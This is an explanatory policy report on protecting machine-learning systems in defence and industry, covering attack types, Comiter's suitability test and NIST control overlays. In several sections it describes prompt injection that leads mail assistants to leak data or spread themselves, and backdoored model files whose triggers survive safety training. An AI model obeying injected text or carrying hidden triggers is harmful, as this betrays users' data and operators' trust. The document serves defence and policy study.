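# Physical and cyber security policy for machine-learning systems in defence and industry

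## What has to be protected, and how machine-learning systems are attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Armed forces use such software to sort surveillance imagery, plan supplies and draft documents, and companies use it in products ranging from spam filters to self-driving cars. Rivals and hostile states have reasons to copy it or make it produce wrong results. Governments have therefore begun to set rules for how its makers and users must protect it, which cover buildings, equipment and staff as well as computer networks. Most of the detailed law so far is American.

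For these rules, a *machine-learning system* is a trained model together with the data, code, hardware and services needed to build and run it. The model is mostly a long list of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts until the model's answers fit the examples. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the number of weights at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions.

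### From raw data to the field

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company builds a system that identifies military vehicles in drone footage and sells it to an army. The work follows roughly the stages that *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019) lists for machine learning in general: gathering data, preparing it, choosing a method, training, improving the result, and deploying the model.

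The company starts with pictures from the army's drones and from public websites, and contract workers label each one "tank" or "truck". The assets at this point are the images, the labels, the servers that store them and the labellers. A careless or bribed labeller is a risk because, as Lohn explains, the system learns whatever patterns it can, whether or not they are worth learning.

The next stage is training, in which engineers write some code, take much more from free software libraries, and often start with a model that another organisation has already trained. They run this on specialised chips in a data centre for hours or months, depending on the size of the job. The assets to protect therefore also include the code, the borrowed model, the chips, the building with its power supply and cooling, and the engineers who hold the passwords.

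Training produces a file of weights, the most compact asset in the chain. It condenses the data, the chip time and the engineers' work into something a person can carry. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits easily on a portable drive. The vehicle spotter would be far smaller. The company will also have several copies, in the main store, in backups and on test machines.

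The model may then be hosted on the company's servers, on machines rented from a cloud provider, in the army's own data centre or on a small computer aboard the drone, and this choice determines who controls access to it. Use in the field means that the camera, the radio link, the drone and the operator who decides whether to trust the model's output also need protection. An enemy may shoot down the drone and take it apart to recover any model weights stored on board.

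Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through the same stages but involve more organisations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A weakness in one *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can spread to every product that relies on it.

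Herpig divides the places where an attacker can strike into the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world. Security rules are hard to apply to the outside world because an army cannot fence off the road its drone is filming the way it can fence off its data centre.

### Cyber and physical security

Herpig adopts NIST's definition of information security as the protection of information and information systems against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The aim is to preserve their *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read them, integrity means that nobody has tampered with them and they do what their owner intends, and availability means that they work when somebody needs them. Cyber security pursues these aims through software and networks, using passwords,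 encryption and monitoring. Physical security protects buildings, equipment and people with locks, guards and alarms.

Physical and cyber security often overlap. A technician with a badge for the server room can bypass the firewall by taking out a disk and copying it. If the company encrypted the disk and the technician lacks the key, the copy is worthless, and a cyber measure has made up for a physical failure. Conversely, a remote intruder may break into the network that runs a data centre's cooling and force the operator to shut down the chips.

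### The main kinds of attack

The terms below recur in every proposal for protecting these systems.

| Attack | What happens, with an example | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. Stickers on a stop sign make a car's software see a speed limit. | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | The attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Spammers flood a mail filter until it accepts junk as normal. | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
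| Prompt injection | The attacker hides text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. An email makes a mail assistant forward private messages. | Any of the three |
| Model extraction | The attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times, without taking its weights. A rival rebuilds a paid service from its answers. | Confidentiality |
| Theft of weights | The attacker copies the weights themselves. An intruder downloads the file from a storage server. | Confidentiality |
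| Tampered model file | A supplier or intruder passes on a model with hidden faults or hostile code. A downloaded model misreads any vehicle that carries a certain painted mark. | Integrity, and whatever the hostile code can reach |
| Insider action | Someone with authorised access does harm, on purpose or by mistake. An engineer leaves a training database open to the internet. | Any of the three |

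Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That division suits a research catalogue, but a policy has to cover both kinds of attack because either can be used to steal a model.

### How small changes add up to a wrong answer

Evasion is the strangest item in the table, and a little arithmetic removes most of the strangeness. The simplest image classifier is a linear one. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and reads the sign of the total:

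score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a positive score means "tank" and a negative one "truck". The picture has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants to hide a tank darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. A change of 0.02 is about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital photograph, too little for anyone to see. Each one lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But there are 10,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

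10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A tank that scored +1 now scores −1, and the classifier reports a truck.

Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's effect, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against an opponent. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which gave this account of evasion, points out that the effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the attacker in the example would shift the score by only 0.02.

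The 2014 paper also proposed that neural networks, the layered models behind modern image and language systems, fail for the same reason, because they behave almost like linear classifiers close to any given picture. This explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original pictures and their altered versions did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the output was less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The sum above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only an intuitive guide for more complicated models.

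The attacks work on neural networks whichever explanation is right. Lohn ran one against a common image-recognition model, using published techniques and a free online computing service. The model first classified a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown University building with a tower, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. This was a reasonable label, since the model had not learned the category "university". After Lohn altered the photograph, it looked the same to a person, but the model classified it as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

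Calculations of this kind are easiest for an attacker who has the weights, but keeping the weights secret does not prevent evasion. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that need only the model's answers, typically to fewer than 1,000 queries, and methods in which the attacker designs the altered picture against a substitute model and then uses it against the real one.

### What attackers do outside the laboratory

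Most real attackers use cruder methods than invisible pixel changes. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to the workings of deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they concluded that such changes were not a significant concern for those systems. Few of the relevant adversaries can edit the pixels that reach the model, and those who can might as well replace the whole picture. An attacker without that access must fool the camera with a physical object or a projected image, which costs more and tends to work in some video frames but not others. They also found that the weak point was often the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models.

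Recorded cases support their view. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for American state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's photographs. The figure covers all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In another case, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Military users may also face expensive physical attacks that a fraudster would skip but a well-funded state can afford. Lohn recounts how the Chinese company Tencent showed in 2019 that a small sticker on the road could make a self-steering Tesla veer.

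Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to reach the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult in practice, but they list three examples. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation, in under 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Google's Gmail filter. Somebody also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family of malware. All three models kept learning from data that strangers sent. An owner can prevent this kind of attack by freezing the model before deployment, though the original training data may still be poisoned. If a model is trained on pages from across the web, an attacker may be able to buy some of the web addresses on a published list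 of training sources and change what they show.

A poisoned model can appear to work normally. Lohn imagines an automatic ordering system trained on tampered records, from which it learns to halve Syria's usual supply of tank oil the month after more than 10,000 screws are sent to Kazakhstan. The system would pass every ordinary check until someone ordered enough screws to trigger the cut.

An attacker can achieve the same result more directly by altering the finished model file. Developers who start from someone else's model inherit any hidden triggers in it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such triggers survived both the buyer's own further training and additional safety training. The vehicle spotter's engineers could do everything right after downloading a tampered model and still ship a system with the painted-mark fault.

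Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, so a sentence in a web page can take effect as though the user had typed it. The consequences depend on what the model can access. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that makes the model carry out a long, pointless task (availability), misreport its sources (integrity), or send a user's private data to an outside address (confidentiality). They also describe an email that would spread itself by telling each recipient's mail assistant to send copies to the whole address book. Prompt injection is more dangerous in *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as browsing or running code, because a hijacked model can then take those actions.

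Model extraction and theft of weights call for different defences. In extraction, an attacker uses queries that the service is built to answer to create an imitation of the model. Research reviewed by Vassilev and colleagues finds that this cannot reproduce a model exactly, but the imitation performs about as well on the task. Researchers have also recovered some internal details of commercial language models by queries alone. A thief who takes the weights has the exact model, can run it without the developer's restrictions, and can study it for the weaknesses that make evasion easy. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, a 2026 US Senate bill treats the theft of model weights as a national security incident. One of its sponsors, Senator Jim Banks, told Vincent that adversaries are working to steal "our most sensitive technology",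 though this warning is not evidence that a particular theft took place.

The title of the same bill includes *insider threat*, a justified concern because staff can do damage without any of the techniques above. An engineer who trains the model can alter its data, a storage administrator can copy the weights, and a maintenance contractor can cut the power, perhaps by accident. Lohn notes that lost availability has attracted the least machine-learning research of the three kinds of damage. Yet a fire in the data centre would disrupt a unit that depends on a remote model, just as a hack would.

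### Why one attack can harm both sectors

The invented company sold its product to one army. In reality, defence and industry are more closely tied, because the US Department of Defense now buys access to the general-purpose models that civilian customers use. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The announcement does not show how much the department actually spent.

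Not long afterwards the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to its staff. Agreements with eight companies followed on 1 May 2026: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports, such as DW's, list seven because the department added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was not included after a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models.

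The department announced the May agreements under the administration's name for it, the Department of War. The agreements provide for the companies' products to run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which the department's release identifies as classified. The release also says that 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and set up hundreds of thousands of agents. These are the department's own figures and measure use rather than value, but they show how far the exposure already extends. A foreign intelligence service that steals a frontier model from its developer gains a copy of something the US military may be relying on. If someone poisons the data behind that model, the same update can carry the fault to both a bank and a military headquarters.

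### The American rules in brief

Several sets of American rules already apply to machine-learning systems, and all of them predate the current models. The most relevant guides in NIST's SP 800 series on information security are SP 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards ("controls") for federal systems, and SP 800-171, a shorter list for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. A control can be as simple as a log of who enters the server room.

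This information is *controlled unclassified information*, which is not secret but which rules require its holders to protect, such as technical drawings for military equipment. NIST's lists become binding on a defence contractor through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which writes security and incident-reporting duties into defence contracts. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors meet those duties, through self-assessment or outside inspection depending on the sensitivity of the work.

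*National security system* is a legal category for government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The strictest security rules apply to these systems, whoever supplied the software.

An AI company can come under the contractor rules without realising it. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, a company may receive controlled unclassified information through proposals, technical support or contract administration even when its product runs entirely on the customer's machines. It may then need a separate computing environment that meets SP 800-171. Prompts, outputs and logs can also contain such information, whether or not the company trains on them.

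The copy of the vehicle spotter on the army's classified network falls under the regime for national security systems. The support engineer's notes about a radar fault may fall under SP 800-171, through DFARS. The original weights, on the company's servers, may fall under neither, because those rules apply to government information and government systems, and a commercial model that the company trained on its own data is not obviously either.

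## The case for security rules made for AI and matched to its use

Security rules written for machine learning could cover the commercial models that existing rules miss. Supporters argue that trained models have weaknesses that ordinary security rules were not written to address. The seriousness of these weaknesses depends on what the model is used for, so someone must examine each use before deciding how to protect it, or whether to use machine learning for it at all.

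Marcus Comiter turned this view into a plan for regulation in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard and a non-resident fellow of its Belfer Center, a policy institute. He wrote before chatbots were in common use, and most of his examples are classifiers that sort pictures, posts or sounds.

### Why Comiter expected attacks

Comiter argues that evasion and poisoning exploit the way machine learning works, whereas most software flaws are mistakes that a programmer can correct once they are found. A training set is finite, but an attacker can alter an object in endless ways, so some alterations will always be new to the model. The model also learns only from its data, so corrupting the data corrupts the model. And because engineers cannot fully explain how a neural network reaches its answers, they may be unable to tell whether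 a model is under attack or just performing badly. Good IT security can keep intruders away from the data, but it cannot remove these weaknesses.

Comiter also expected attacks to get easier, as deepfakes had. The deepfake technique came from advanced research, but amateurs made large numbers of the videos once somebody packaged the technique as an app. Comiter thought attack tools could be packaged the same way in a weekend. Lohn found the coding just as easy when he altered his photograph of Healy Hall. He made many versions in one afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code that ran in about a second.

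Attackers do not necessarily use tools just because they are cheap. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, notes that little is known about attacks on systems in real use, and Evtimov and colleagues judged invisible pixel changes a minor concern for the commercial systems they studied. Comiter's prediction is more convincing for adversaries with a lot to gain and the resources to prepare, such as foreign armies.

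### The five exposed areas

Comiter singles out five areas, which are content filters, the military, law enforcement, commercial systems that take over human tasks, and civil society. Content filters are included because social networks depend on them heavily. Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and software flagged 96 percent of them. An attack on a filter also triggers no alert, because the forbidden post just stays up.

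Enemies will capture military equipment with models on board. Military training data is expensive to collect, so branches have good reason to share it. One theft or poisoning of shared data can then affect every model built from it. An enemy who finds a working attack may also save it for a decisive battle, leaving the defender with no earlier failure to learn from.

Police forces use similar tools, but most are small, buy finished products from private companies, and lack the expertise to check them or the purchasing power to insist on better security.

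Among commercial systems, Comiter worries most about self-driving vehicles and airport identity kiosks. He sees a trade-off in how firms obtain their models. If each firm builds its own, an attack on one does little harm to the rest, but the firms cannot share the cost of defence. A specialist supplier serving the whole industry can afford better protection, but an attack that defeats its model works against every customer.

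In civil society, the person attacking an AI system can be the one who needs protection. Patterned glasses that confuse face recognition could help a kidnapper avoid the police or a Uighur in Xinjiang avoid the Chinese state. Publishing a defence against such glasses would therefore help both American institutions and repressive governments. Comiter leaves open what a government should do about that.

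### What operators would have to do

Comiter's remedy is a set of "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that businesses follow to protect card payments. Before adopting a system, an operator would carry out a *suitability test* made up of five questions:

1. What value does the system add?
2. How easily could an adversary attack it?
3. What damage would an attack do?
4. What would it cost to go without the system?
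5. What alternatives are there?

The result can range from full automation, through human oversight of varying strictness, to no use of AI. Systems already in service would go through the same test, and the most vulnerable would go offline until their operators had fixed them.

The operator would also review its data, checking whether an adversary could have manipulated what the sensors recorded or knew that data was being collected, who prepared the data, what errors it contains, and what is missing. For critical systems, Comiter would prohibit data sharing by default and allow only written exceptions. This conflicted with the Department of Defense's policy at the time, which described shared data and reusable tools as a foundation of its AI work.

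Once the system is running, the operator would guard datasets and models as carefully as passwords, encrypt them, and ensure that someone who captures a device cannot extract the model. The operator would also watch for signs that someone is preparing an attack, which may not involve a break-in. Comiter gives the example of a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user could be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that gets through.

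The operator would need a plan for responding to an attack and a map of the data, tools and models that its systems share, so that it can immediately identify which other systems might also be affected. The plan should include a way of working without the model. After the 2019 mass shooting in New Zealand, Facebook's software removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company had to catch the remaining 300,000 by other means. If someone tampers with a road sign, the police would have to send an officer immediately, because a driverless car may drive straight past the sign.

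### Who would enforce the rules

Comiter would require compliance for government uses of AI, for sales of AI to the government, and for private uses in which an attack could severely harm the public. Compliance would be optional for other private uses. A government body could apply for a waiver if a successful attack on its system would have no effect.

He proposed that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the Department of Defense's main AI projects at the time, oversee the armed forces' use of AI. The department merged the center into the CDAO in 2022. The Department of Justice would deal with police forces and could attach conditions to its grants. Road-safety regulators would oversee self-driving cars, the Federal Trade Commission would cover consumer products, and Congress could legislate for social networks.

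The military regulator would have the easier job in some respects, because it would belong to the organisation that buys and runs the systems and could draw on classified networks and in-house security staff. Civilian regulators would oversee companies ranging from start-ups to the largest corporations. Comiter wants them to write detailed tests for risky fields and general guidance for the others, and to treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made an honest effort at the suitability test. The buyer of a self-driving car also owns the computer that holds the model, so the manufacturer has to protect the model from the car's lawful owner, a problem armies do not have with their own equipment.

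He admits that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check systems for bias, because they rely on published data, methods and models. Publishing these also helps attackers, so he suggests letting a trusted third party do the audit in private.

### Judging the threat case by case

Lohn also wants policymakers to weigh risks against benefits in each case, though he proposes no compliance programme. Few people have a reason to attack a film recommendation service, whereas national security systems attract skilled and well-funded adversaries. He compares machine-learning flaws to hardware flaws, which are much harder to repair than ordinary software bugs, and adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Some precautions have side effects. For example, freezing a model to protect it from poisoning gives evasion attackers a fixed target.

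Lohn therefore puts more trust in the system around the model. A self-driving car may misread a doctored stop sign and still stop, because its laser detects crossing traffic or its instructions forbid it to enter a blind junction at speed. He accepts that attackers sometimes defeat the backup too, or find a single point of failure.

Herpig's method for making the judgement that Comiter and Lohn call for is the *threat model*, a written set of assumptions about who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A criminal gang might lock the computers that run a model and demand a ransom. A business rival or a spy service with economic aims would more likely attack the training environment to steal the design and the data. A military unit might only want to get past an automated weapon undetected, and could do that by changing its appearance. Defending against each of these threats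 means spending on a different part of the system.

Herpig thought the danger was greatest in national security, where a model designed without an opponent in mind might face the world's strongest armies. He called for thorough penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and fail-safes there, with a human always able to intervene. His list for further policy work included guidelines for protecting classified training data, ways to reconstruct an attack afterwards, and security standards for each field. He also pointed out that most countries depend on the United States or China for advanced machine learning, so their armies inherit risks from suppliers they do not control. His October 2020 follow-up dealt with that supply chain.

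### One classifier, two uses

Suppose one company sells the same image classifier to a supermarket chain, which wants to sort warehouse stock, and to an army, which wants to pick out vehicles in drone video. Comiter's five questions might have these answers.

| Question | Sorting shop stock | Finding vehicles in drone video |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Saves hours of sorting | Searches more video than analysts can watch |
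| Ease of attack | Easy: anyone can buy the goods and put a sticker on a box | Easy: the enemy owns the vehicles and can photograph and repaint them |
| Damage | A box sits on the wrong shelf until the next stock count | The army misses an armoured column, or takes a civilian lorry for a military one |
| Cost of going without | Extra wages | Hours of video that nobody watches |
| Alternatives | Barcodes or sorting by hand | Analysts, radar and other sensors, with gaps in coverage |

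The ease of attack hardly differs. Keeping the training data secret would not help the army much either, as Comiter shows with a system that recognises enemy aircraft by radar. The enemy has the aircraft, so it can collect its own data, train a copy of the model and practise attacking it.

The answers differ on damage and on how much an attacker stands to gain. The supermarket could let the classifier run unattended and find errors through its regular stock counts. It might still choose barcodes, but for reasons of cost. The army could use the classifier to direct analysts to promising video, while requiring separate confirmation before anyone fires. The analysts should also look at a sample of the video that the model marked as empty, because checking only the video it flagged would never reveal a vehicle it had missed.

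Ordinary accuracy tests conceal this difference. Say the classifier misses 2 percent of vehicles, and the misses are independent of one another. The chance that it misses all five lorries in a column is then

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0000000032

or about one in 300 million. In practice bad light or weather would affect all five and raise the figure. But if the enemy discovers a paint pattern that works, it can paint all five lorries and the whole column may vanish at once. The supermarket has no opponent with a reason to do that to its tins of soup.

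Comiter considers filtering extremist content a suitable use of AI, even though the filter is easy to attack, because a social network whose filter is defeated is no worse off than one without a filter. The same reasoning applies to the drone classifier only while the army keeps its analysts. If commanders cut the analysts' jobs because the classifier performs well in peacetime, a successful attack leaves the army worse off than before it bought the classifier.

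The supermarket's low rating could also be misleading, because an enemy that obtained its copy of the model could use it to design camouflage against the army's. Attacks designed on a substitute model often work, although Lohn notes that forcing a particular wrong answer is harder without the exact model. A map of shared components would reveal the link, but only if the supplier told both customers what their systems had in common. Comiter's condition on government sales would at least make the supplier subject to the compliance rules through its army contract.

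### Testing, red teams and what governments took up

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, focused on testing. In a July 2020 memo, NSCAI (2020) urged the Department of Defense to develop a testing framework for AI, build tools for setting up testbeds, and have partner laboratories try out commercial products. In *Chapter 7* of its March 2021 final report, the commission concluded that traditional testing cannot show that an AI system will perform as intended, and called for an entirely new kind of testing.

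The commission wanted the department to test continuously and update its test ranges, and NIST to keep standards, measures and tools current with help from industry. It also wanted AI components that check incoming and outgoing data, and "aggressive stress testing" of whole systems. Industrial Cyber, in *AI technologies could be used in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, NSCAI warns*, reported that the commission also demanded that the government apply security measures throughout the life of its AI systems, including those it buys commercially.

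A *red team*, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, often does this sort of stress testing. Comiter thought the US military should develop attacks on enemy AI and then use them to test its own systems. Lohn is more doubtful about the offensive part of that idea, because the United States has the most to lose if attacks on AI become normal.

Adoption has been patchy. *AI Security*, an article about the commission, says that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 included more than 19 recommendations from the commission's final report. But the act became law two months before the report came out, so Congress must have been working from earlier proposals. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, acknowledged that companies already used red teams and that earlier executive action had stressed their importance. But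 it said the next administration still had to make them a routine part of checking both civilian and military AI.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* gives security engineers and data scientists a structured way to discuss threats, since few people have both sets of skills. Microsoft's adoption of threat modelling is hardly proof of Herpig's influence, because he was already citing the company's security work in 2019. Comiter's idea of security as a condition of sale has a counterpart in the US defence law of December 2025, but the resemblance does not show where Congress got the idea.

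### Subjective tests and duplicate rules

Critics can object that a suitability test merely formalises an opinion. Two careful assessors may disagree about the value of searching drone video, and an agency that badly wants a system will tend to assess it leniently. Comiter agrees that value is subjective, but replies that operators would have to defend their answers to an auditor and that regulators would write specific measures for the fields that need close oversight. A threat model also helps, because it records the assumptions so others can challenge them.

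That makes a judgement easier to check, but assessors still have poor evidence. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners use AI. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker information that real attackers seldom have. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* found the same fault in academic experiments and little empirical work elsewhere. An assessor who relies on published attacks may therefore overrate the danger to an ordinary firm. The same attacks may be realistic for an army whose drone has come down behind enemy lines. Treating honest effort leniently is also risky, because a company could learn to produce good paperwork instead of good security.

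The other objection is that a regime for AI would repeat existing rules. Comiter concedes this in part, since stealing a dataset or swapping a model file is an ordinary intrusion that ordinary defences make harder. Microsoft also warns that neglecting traditional threats makes attacks on machine learning easier. Supporters of AI-specific rules reply that ordinary defences don't cover the rest of the problem. An enemy can repaint its own lorries so that a model misreads them, which a firewall can't prevent and a software update can't fully fix. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* criticises many senior leaders for still approaching AI security as they would the security of any other system.

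Comiter also avoids some duplication by giving the work to existing regulators instead of a new agency. Even so, separate rules could widen the gap between AI security and conventional cyber security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a review finding that AI and conventional cyber red teams work mostly apart, with their own researchers and conferences, to the detriment of both. If each group also had its own rulebook and inspectors, a supplier to both the supermarket and the army could face two audits of the same server. The case for special rules is stronger where ordinary ones offer little, especially on whether to use a model for a given job and how to carry on when it fails.

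## The case for extending existing cybersecurity rules to AI

Most of the technology around a model is ordinary computing. The vehicle spotter's weights are stored in a file on a server, its training code runs on a standard operating system, and its engineers log in with passwords. Security staff have had rules for files, servers and passwords for decades. Some experts argue that the cheapest way to improve security is to apply those rules properly to AI and write new ones only where the old ones leave a gap. A company that supplies both the supermarket and the army could then give them much the same paperwork.

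When NIST began work on AI security guidance, members of the public asked it to extend existing frameworks to cover AI's specific risks instead of creating new ones. NIST (2025) listed this among the main comments in its slides for an April 2025 workshop.

### The 2022 workshop

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center brought together company security staff, academics who study attacks on models, lawyers and government officials. Lohn was one of the organisers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) gives the recommendations that most participants supported, though not every author endorsed all of them.

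The participants accepted, as Comiter and Lohn do, that a flaw in a model is unlike an ordinary software bug and harder to repair. They added that retraining can make the model worse at its normal task, and that the flaw may come and go. If the company retrains the vehicle spotter every week and the army adjusts its own copy, a paint pattern that fools one version may not fool the next. People may also disagree about whether there is a flaw. Someone who walks past a face-recognition camera in sunglasses could be attacking it or could just be wearing them because of the sun.

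Even so, the participants thought these differences too small to justify separate processes. Musser and colleagues want organisations to include AI in their existing risk management, from design onwards, and to experiment with tools that security professionals already share. These include CVE, a public catalogue that numbers known flaws, and CVSS, a system for scoring their severity. A security team normally removes a bug by installing a patch, but with a model it will more often leave the flaw in place and limit the damage, for example by having a person confirm the result.

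A catalogue number suits the vehicle spotter less well than a product that is identical for every customer. An entry for a paint pattern would have to list the versions of the spotter that the pattern fools, and possibly nobody has tested every version.

Some precautions are easy to take only before a model is trained. Most machine-learning libraries come with default image-processing functions that attackers can exploit, and engineers can easily choose safer ones at the start. But a model trained on images prepared one way will not work well on images prepared another way without substantial retraining, so a security team that finds the problem late may have to repeat much of the training. The workshop also warned organisations not to hand AI to their existing security teams without giving them extra training and resources, because judging a model's flaws takes different skills.

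The argument is weaker on the law. Musser and colleagues advise adapting cybersecurity law to AI and see no need yet for new hacking offences. Much of the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on unauthorised access, and an enemy who shows a drone a painted lorry has not accessed anything. The workshop's participants thought that other laws probably cover malicious attacks and that a new offence could easily be too broad. They also conceded that no American law imposes clear security duties on the vast majority of companies, and that courts almost never rule clearly on liability for poor security. Extending existing rules does little to protect the vehicle spotter's original weights if no rule already covers the company's servers. As a partial answer, the workshop asked agencies with powers over cybersecurity to write minimum standards for AI, and asked policymakers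 for test facilities or audits as well as standards.

### One control applied to a weights file

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is too long to apply in full. A companion publication groups the controls into *baselines*, which are starting sets for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An *overlay* then adjusts a baseline to one kind of system. It can add controls, fill in values the catalogue leaves blank, or explain how an existing control applies. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline of its first AI overlay, for *predictive AI*, meaning models that sort or forecast, such as the vehicle spotter.

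Control AC-06, *least privilege*, requires an organisation to give users only the access that their work needs. Office administrators think mainly of people when they apply it. The overlay points out that programs need the same treatment. NIST suggests a separate identity for the training pipeline (the chain of programs that turns data into a model), another for the *inference service* that runs the finished model, and another for the software that monitors it. Each would have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. For the file that holds the vehicle spotter's weights, the company might end up with these permissions:

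| Who or what | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Read the images, save a new version of the weights | Overwrite the version in use |
| Inference service | Read the version in use | Change it or send it elsewhere |
| Monitoring software | Read the record of queries and answers | Open the weights file |
| Engineer | Start a training run and see the test results | Download the weights to a laptop |
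| Backup program | Copy the encrypted file | Hold the key that decrypts it |

With the permissions above, a thief cannot get the weights using an engineer's password alone. If every engineer and program instead shared one account that could read everything, a single stolen password would be enough.

The inference service remains a weak point because it has to read the weights to work, so an intruder who takes it over can read them too. The outline therefore adds a control that the moderate baseline leaves out, SC-07(10), which is meant to stop data from leaving the system. NIST applies this control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, assuming that theft may do less damage at that stage and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That assumption looks doubtful for a company whose training servers hold finished weights. NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers, which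 could correct it.

Access rules also don't prevent model extraction, since the attacker may be a paying customer who is entitled to query the model. The outline relies on automated monitoring to flag unusual patterns of activity in these cases.

Painted lorries are harder to deal with. The closest control is SA-15(01), on quality metrics, which says an organisation should not deploy a model until it meets the organisation's own measures. These can include resistance to known attacks, but NIST gives no figure, so one supplier could test a thousand paint patterns and another only ten, and both could report that they had applied the control.

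The outline gives 11 controls as examples. Five are in the moderate baseline, and the other six come from elsewhere in SP 800-53. NIST leaves the wording of all 11 requirements unchanged. It adds explanation to each and fills in a blank in one, the vulnerability-scanning control, by suggesting scans at deployment, after major changes to the model and at regular intervals. This is decent evidence that much of the existing catalogue can be applied to AI, although NIST chose the examples and also invited reviewers to propose controls that the catalogue lacks. NIST's longer list of candidates includes voltage regulation and environmental alarms, so the overlay may cover the machine room as well as the network.

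### Slow progress at NIST

NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved that date to between April and June 2026 and promised the full series in 2027 if resources allowed. But the outline was still the newest document on the project page after NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026.

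The update renamed NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, following an executive order of 29 September 2026 requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The scope is as broad as before and still includes predictive models, language-model assistants, and agents.

The outline assumes that users already have a security programme and that an attack on the AI system would do moderate damage. A start-up might have to build a security programme first. A classifier that helps an army decide where to fire would probably need a stricter baseline.

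NIST is also writing a more general guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and published a preliminary draft in December 2025. It lists results to aim for under the headings of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, whereas an overlay lists controls. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues do not intend it to replace existing frameworks, and they share the 2022 workshop's view that flaws in AI systems differ from those in other software.

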